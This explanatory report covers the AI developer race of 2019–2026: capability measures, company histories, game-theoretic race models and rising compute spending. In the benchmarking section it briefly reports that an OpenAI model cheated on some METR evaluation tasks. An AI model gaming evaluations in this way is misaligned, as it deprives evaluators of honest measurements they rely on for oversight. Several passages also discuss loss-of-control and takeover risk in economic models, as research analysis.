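# Competition between AI developers in the scaling era and what it means for proposals to pause or slow AI

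## Large models, their developers and the scaling era

Since about 2019, a few companies have competed to train ever larger artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly ones that read and write text. In 2019 the best of these models could continue a paragraph, and by late 2026 they could finish programming and research tasks that take skilled people many hours. Much of that improvement came from scale, meaning bigger models, more data and far more computing power, which is why people call this period the scaling era. Proposals to restrain the companies emerged over the same period, from a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause to 2026 plans to limit how fast AI improves.

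### How developers train a model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which word fragment is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers set during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. In training, the developer feeds in passages from an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm compares each prediction with the fragment that actually followed, then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Over trillions of fragments, the model acquires grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the industry, uses the broader term "foundation model" for any large model that is first trained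 on vast data and then adapted to particular tasks.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per fragment of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of text needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of ongoing measurements by the research institute Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The total increase is roughly 10,000-fold. Developers achieved it by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Only a few companies can afford this. "Leading developer" here means a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

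### Measuring what a model can do

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark is useful only for a short time, because it can't separate models that all score near zero or all score near the maximum. The leading models are now near the maximum on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. They all score above 88%, according to Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*.

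The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method assumes that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which governs how quickly scores rise. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the expected score is then an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. The numbers are arbitrary because Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and ten points should represent the same advance anywhere on the scale.

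The main weakness of the ECI is that it assumes a single capability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index at 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software benchmarks alone. Developers can also train for the benchmarks that make up the index, and those benchmarks are tidier than most jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the institute's standard for an employee.

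The other common measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so this figure is not how long GPT-5 can work unattended. The 50% is also an average across tasks, and GPT-5's success rate on individual tasks varied widely. On tasks of about that length,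 it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are imprecise. METR (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The long-run trend, a doubling every six or seven months, is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human timings in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a reanalysis in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

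The bigger problem in 2026 is that METR has nearly run out of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 in its suite take people 16 hours or longer, and METR treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. METR could give no firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR drops those runs, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had written in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

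METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to score, unlike most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with OpenAI's data on its own staff's tasks, and finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer at an 80% success rate. Some of that gap probably comes from the extrapolation rather than the messiness of real work, but it is still a good reason not to apply benchmark horizons directly to jobs.

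### Models inside the company and models on sale

Both measures mostly describe models that the public can use, and a developer often has a better one that it has not yet released. After the main training run, the developer still has to refine the model, test it for dangerous abilities and find enough chips to serve customers. Its own staff can use the model in the meantime. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

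Anthropic's Mythos class of models is a more recent case. METR published a measurement of an early Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026. Claude Fable 5 followed on June 9, and Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* describes it as the first model of that class open to the public. METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks, so Anthropic must have had such a model five or six weeks before the public did, and probably longer.

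Outsiders rarely learn how large the gap is between a company's unreleased models and its public ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives broad conclusions about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. One published chart compares unreleased models with public ones. A forum commenter, dprkay (2026), noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. The gap may therefore sometimes be small. Either way, release dates give a late and incomplete picture of which company is ahead.

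### A short chronology

The table lists the releases that matter most for what follows. Most of the dates from 2023 to mid-2026 come from Epoch AI's record of model releases.

| Date | Release | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | Google DeepMind |
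| September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | OpenAI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI |

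The two o1 models, released in September 2024, were the first reasoning models. Their training rewards them for writing out long workings before they answer, so they can spend more computation on harder questions. According to Epoch AI, its index has risen faster since their release.

During 2025 and 2026 developers also turned their models into agents. An agent is a model inside software that gives it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets it take one step after another until a task is done. Agents first became widely useful for programming and were then used in research and office work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

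No single model was best at everything in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, led a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their new benchmark of 206 professional tasks, but they judged it bad at software engineering. They thought Google's Gemini 4 Neon was much better than its predecessors but still overrated.

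### The companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any cognitive task a person can) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing. Microsoft became the main investor and had put in close to $14 billion by late 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra. Employees who disliked OpenAI's commercial turn left and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a social purpose alongside profit. Anthropic relied on private investors until November 2026, when its initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

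Google DeepMind has a richer parent and has needed less outside money. Google's owner, Alphabet, formed it by merging DeepMind, a British company it had acquired in 2014, with Google Brain. Google Brain's researchers had developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but both groups were slow to see how capable language models would become. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also started late and pays for its models out of advertising revenue. For years it let anyone download the parameters of its Llama models. Korinek and Vipra explain this partly by the models' weakness, arguing that a model behind the best could attract users only if it was free.

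Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, started xAI in March 2023. Its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three within 17 months, which suggests that a newcomer with enough money could nearly match the leading developers, at least at that stage. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026.

In China, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group Alibaba funds the Qwen models from its own business. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, is a start-up founded in 2023 with Alibaba among its backers. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM models. All four have released models with open weights, which anyone can download and run independently.

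The history of these companies raises the questions of how their rivalry changed the pace of progress that better chips and new ideas would have brought anyway, and how much of that progress anyone could have foreseen. The answers affect what can be expected of proposals to pause or slow development. A limit on computing power would have a fairly predictable effect if capability rose steadily with computing power, but it might come too late or restrain the wrong thing if capability rose through sudden advances that nobody expected.

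## What makes competition between developers a race

A race is competition in which arriving before a rival brings a prize, so each competitor gains by going faster than it otherwise would. A software company with no rivals still has a reason to hurry, because every month of delay costs it a month of sales. In a race, the order of arrival adds a further reason. If the first developer with a model that can do a programmer's job would win most of the customers and keep them, a month saved is worth far more than a month's sales. But if customers switch every few weeks to whichever model is then best, being first is worth only a few weeks' sales, and the developers are in ordinary market competition over price and quality.

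The textbook example of a race is a patent race, where the winner gets an exclusive legal right and a company that finishes a week later gets nothing. Being first matters less in AI, because a developer in second place can still sell its model, and in late 2026 different indexes put different developers first. An early arrival still improves a developer's odds of winning customers, investors and skilled staff, and perhaps gives it a lead that grows by itself if AI takes over more of the research that produces its successors. The losers of a patent race also mostly waste their own money, whereas the models of an AI race discussed below include a disaster that would hurt every competitor, whoever caused it.

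In an arms race, states build up their forces because their rivals do, often with no set end point. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe competition between the United States and China in these terms in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and warn that it could end with one state overtaken by its rival, with a war, or with humans losing control of the AI. Companies can also cause that loss of control, but a company that falls behind faces bankruptcy rather than attack. Companies in one country are also subject to a government that can bind them all, while states have no such authority above them.

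### Rivals who would both rather go slowly

Suppose two developers would each prefer to go slowly, but neither believes that the other will. They are in a race by the definition above, because each expects to lose something by arriving second and speeds up to avoid that loss. This race would end if each came to believe that the other would go slowly. Other developers might speed up even if they were certain that their rival had slowed.

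In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whether or not the other slows, even though both would be better off if both slowed. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side does best by slowing if the other slows and by racing if the other races.

The chance of disaster can decide which game the developers are in, as a philosophy teacher argues in the forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Its model has two sides, and slowing means not building the dangerous system at all. To put numbers on it, suppose that winning safely is worth 10 to a developer, losing to a rival −10, a disaster −90, and nobody building the system 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. With a 5% chance that whoever builds the system loses control of it, the expected payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma (A's payoff comes first in each cell):

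| 5% chance of disaster | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A gets more by racing in both columns, and so does B in both rows, so they end up at −4.5 each when they could have had 0. Raising the chance of disaster to 20% and leaving everything else alone produces an assurance game:

| 20% chance of disaster | B slows | B races |
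|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

The expected payoff from racing against a rival who holds back is now −10. If W is the value of winning, D the size of the loss in a disaster and q the probability of disaster, this payoff falls to zero when q = W / (W + D). That threshold is 10% in this example, where disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. It would be 50% if the two were equal in size and 1% if disaster were 99 times as bad.

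In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow does very little by itself, because each developer gains 5 by breaking it while the other keeps it. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine or the prospect of later retaliation. In the assurance game, neither developer gains by breaking a promise that the other is keeping, so the promise can hold without penalties if each believes the other will keep it. With the payoffs in the second table, A should slow if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that B will. That threshold rises closer to the crossover, reaching 81% when the chance of disaster is 12%.

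This bears on two objections quoted in the essay. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, thinks the chance of doom would have to be well above 50% to deter anyone, because a side that loses has no way to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks any treaty would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. The essay's reply to Ash is that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. That is correct, but the amount of trust required does depend on it. If the penalty for losing in the second table is 30 instead of 10, A needs to be 62% sure of B rather than 44%. So the fear of a rival's secret breakthrough makes the good outcome harder to reach, but it doesn't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

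Both tables also assume that the two developers agree about the danger. If A thinks the chance of disaster is 5% and B thinks it is 20%, A will race regardless, and B, knowing this, will race too, so one optimistic developer is enough to make both race. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more for an AI takeover, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance is "not zero". The leading developers may well disagree, then, about which game they are playing.

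*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the race to artificial general intelligence as one in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision whether to race. The right-hand column of the second table gives an example. When B races, the risk of disaster lowers A's payoff by 18 whether or not A races, so A's choice depends only on who wins. The risk cancels out only if the rival is going to race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, because they think the risks are larger and the winner's advantage less certain than supporters of racing suppose. They believe, in other words, that q is high and W is low, which makes the race an assurance game.

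### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers choose to give up, whereas the two tables cover only whether they choose to race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. It then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

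A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Under three assumptions about what the teams know, Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

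s = μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins with safety Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner runs a 70% risk of disaster, because any more caution would tempt the second team to cut its own safety and overtake.

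Putting μ = 2 into these formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More information raises the danger here because teams learn when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by cutting corners, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Teams without this information don't react to either situation. Adding teams also raises the danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning by being careful and because the gap between the top two tends to shrink (it averages μ/(n + 1)). Neither effect always holds. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the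 race slightly safer if capability matters enough. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

The model leaves out a lot. Teams choose once and can't respond to each other afterwards, and the race ends with a single winner. Still, it shows how a small lead can be more dangerous than a large one, which is relevant when measurements put several leading developers within a few points of each other.

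### How much speed the prize adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that choose their speed while their safety effort stays fixed. The model covers a "takeoff period" in which AI does more and more of the research on its successors. This period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

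Developers compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning it but doesn't guarantee a win. With Gan's numbers, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Developers also share the hazard, meaning the rate at which a catastrophe might occur, because a catastrophe from any developer's models wipes out the value of all of them.

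Delay can reduce this hazard because safety research continues in the meantime, so the developer reaches each dangerous stage knowing more. But delay also extends the time during which dangerous models exist. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month. If developers learned nothing from safety research, this value would be negative because delay would only add exposure, and developers would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. The case for slowing in this model therefore depends on safety research reducing the hazard by more than the extra exposure adds.

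How valuable must a month be before a racing developer will accept the delay? Gan's baseline has N = 3 developers, a discount rate r of 0.25% a month, a contest sensitivity κ of 0.075 (how strongly an early arrival improves the odds) and a prize share π of 0.5 (the prize as a fraction of everything the developers stand to gain). One month of delay costs a developer:

- 0.25% of its expected payoff, because the payoff comes later;
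- κ(N − 1)π / N = 2.5%, because its odds of winning the prize fall.

That makes 2.75%. A developer that slows alone reduces only the danger from its own models, one third of the total. It therefore needs a month to be worth three times as much before the delay pays:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%.

Under a common rule, which binds every leading developer, they all slow together and the danger from all of them falls. Nobody loses ground, because one of them still gets the prize. The hurdle is then r, or 0.25%, which is 33 times lower.

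| Arrangement in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
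| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the racing speed rather than deriving it. The calibration assumes that racing developers use half their computing power for capability research, then sets κ so that they choose to do so. Given those inputs, the model produces the comparison with other arrangements. The 69 months also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. Otherwise, a developer using 0.06% of it for research would take far longer.

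The comparison also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but a racing developer's hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. Removing the prize's link to speed then closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 91% in the baseline. These shares also depend on what one removes first. If developers already counted all the danger from their own models, removing the link would account for only 39% of the baseline gap. Below about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no value of κ reproduces the assumed racing speed, because developers would go faster than that even without the contest. They discount later payoffs, and each counts only a third of the danger it adds.

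One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. By Gan's formula, about 14 of the 18 percentage points come from the restrained developer's own slowdown and only about 4 from its rivals' response. A milder cut, to 10%, achieves a slightly larger share, 30%, of what a common rule at that level would. Rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each developer has anyway, but if the prize is small, a small cut by one developer could make the others speed up.

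A surprising result of Gan's model is that developers would slow to the pace of a common rule if each immediately published all its findings about capability. A discovery would then move all the developers forward together, so nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would also raise the danger and bring forward the arrival date for the whole group in the same proportion, so each would make the same trade-off between danger and earlier arrival as a common rule.

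Gan treats this as an ideal case. Delaying publication by a few months or keeping any research private would bring back some of the contest, and foreign developers could read the findings too. The result also doesn't apply directly to open-weight models such as Qwen or Kimi. Their developers let others use a finished model, often without revealing everything they learned in making it, and have had the model for some time before they release it.

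More competitors generally mean more danger in these models, though the reasons differ. In Gan's model, each additional developer has its own computing power, and the hurdle rises because there are more rivals to take the prize from. This assumes that adding a developer does not in itself add danger. If every developer brings its own fixed amount of danger, each may go more slowly as the number of developers grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

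*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead keeps the industry's total resources fixed and lets firms divide them between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once one of them reaches artificial general intelligence. The paper also finds a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Likewise, in the second payoff table, mutual racing is worth −18 to each developer, yet each still races if it expects the other to. A company's willingness to race is therefore poor evidence that it expects to benefit.

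### What rivals can see of each other

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, and the developers in Gan's model choose a constant share of computing power, so neither can watch a rival and react, as real companies do all the time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete halt to full speed, which is set at 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate g. Once the more capable firm's technology is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

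The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how risky it would be to race forever from the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain pacing;
- between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and constant racing no longer is.

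With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The middle region works like an assurance game. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the effective hazard is 0.9 and a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The firm would earn 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slowed until the rival caught up, and 0.3448 if it raced at once. So it races, although both firms would do better if both paced.

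When risk is low, the firms earn more if both race than if both pace, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Whenever both would earn more by pacing, pacing is also an equilibrium, because each firm can see the other speed up and respond by racing, which removes the gain from cheating. This result is more encouraging than the one-shot tables, but it applies to firms that count only their own lost profits. The risk could be far too high for everyone else even when both firms are happy to race.

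Even in the pacing equilibrium, a leader will not slow down if its capabilities are already too far above the safety threshold, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can advance capabilities.

The threat of retaliation works only if firms can detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. At high enough risk, pacing can survive any delay, and at low risk it fails however short the delay is. In between, it survives only if the delay is short enough, since a firm could otherwise build a lasting lead before its rival noticed. Such delays happen in practice, as Anthropic's Mythos models showed. Placing an outside evaluator in each company to report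 on unreleased models would in effect shorten the delay.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the effect depends on what competitors can do with the information. In a race with one decision, a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety, and nobody can respond later. When firms can keep adjusting, each can use the same knowledge to check that the other is still going slowly. The leading developers look closer to the second case, since they release new models every few months. That might change if a developer came to believe that its next model would settle the race, because retaliation would then come too late.

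### People playing the race

These models assume that competitors calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, which tied players split.

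Choosing Unsafe carried a risk of a setback, which could make a player who won or tied lose everything they had earned in the task. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players could see each other's previous move, progress and accumulated risk. The analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs.

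Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. A separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices, but their rival's last move did. When a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

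The evidence that people take risks because they are falling behind, the effect that gave the paper its title, is weaker than the evidence that they copy a rival's risk-taking. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. But this result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the pattern reversed slightly, and players who were ahead were a little more likely to choose Unsafe again.

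Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, and show associations rather than causes. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take without one. The players were also individuals in a short online game, without the boards, investors or regulators that a company answers to.

Most importantly for a pause, a player's Unsafe choices could ruin only that player, whereas the disaster in the models above would hit everyone. The payoffs also gave the pair no reason to slow down together within a round, since each player earned 2 units if both chose Unsafe and only 1 if both chose Safe. The experiment therefore shows that people tend to speed up when their rival does, but it did not offer them an agreement to slow down that both would have wanted to keep.

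## How rivalry raised spending on training

For an AI developer, going faster mostly means spending more. The cost of a training run is roughly the cost of using its chips for as long as the run lasts, so

training compute = money spent × operations per dollar.

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the computing power that a dollar of chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. The match is partly luck because the figures cover different periods. The training compute figure starts in 2020 and the chip figure in 2023, and performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, when buyers began switching to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A separate Epoch AI series, which includes models going back to 2016, shows training costs rising only 2.4-fold a year.

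On the recent figures, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Training compute grew more than 600-fold in four years, whereas better chips would have raised it only about fivefold if budgets had stayed flat. Explaining the growth therefore mostly means explaining why companies kept raising their budgets.

### Moves and replies

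Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI is the best-documented case. In 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent a four-page email titled "thoughts on OpenAI" to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, saying he feared that Microsoft was falling far behind in AI (Confino, 2024). Scott had at first been dismissive, but he became "very, very worried" about Google's advantage after comparing Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's, according to Quartz. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief, and Microsoft put its first billion dollars into OpenAI. Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* attributes the investment to Scott's alarm. The email was released, heavily redacted, in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Microsoft announced a much larger investment in January 2023, reportedly $10 billion.

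Google's managers responded to ChatGPT in December 2022, a few weeks after its release, by declaring a "code red" and moving staff onto AI products. Alphabet merged its two AI groups in April 2023 and released Gemini that December.

Amazon and Google both backed Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion by April 2026, when it promised up to $25 billion more, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Fortune (2026) reported that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic by June 2026 and had pledged up to $40 billion that April. Both investors therefore also gained a large customer. Google's position is odder because it supplies Anthropic's chips and owns part of the company, yet competes with its models.

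The companies also kept overtaking each other in the size of their data centres. The usual measure of size is the H100 equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which was the standard AI chip of 2023. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

| Date | Largest known AI data centre | Developer it served | H100 equivalents |
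|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | Anthropic | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
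| November 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI | 1,500,000 |

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so Meta and Amazon could hardly have ordered their expansions of early 2026 in response to each other's openings a month or two before, even though the timing looks like a bidding war. If they were responding to rivals at all, it was probably to plans announced much earlier.

OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Sam Altman told staff to put off work on advertising and other products and concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The order's effect on OpenAI's spending is unclear, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's spending on computing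 and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so other companies pay for much of the construction and report it as capital spending, which is money put into long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the forecasts of the four largest spenders. Microsoft's third-quarter figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

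| Company | 2026 forecast, early in the year | 2026 forecast, October | Spent in third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |

The four spent 84% more in that quarter than a year earlier, and expected to spend a total of $720–740 billion in 2026. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from their business after capital spending, fell 70% in a year. Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of the cash its operations brought in, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

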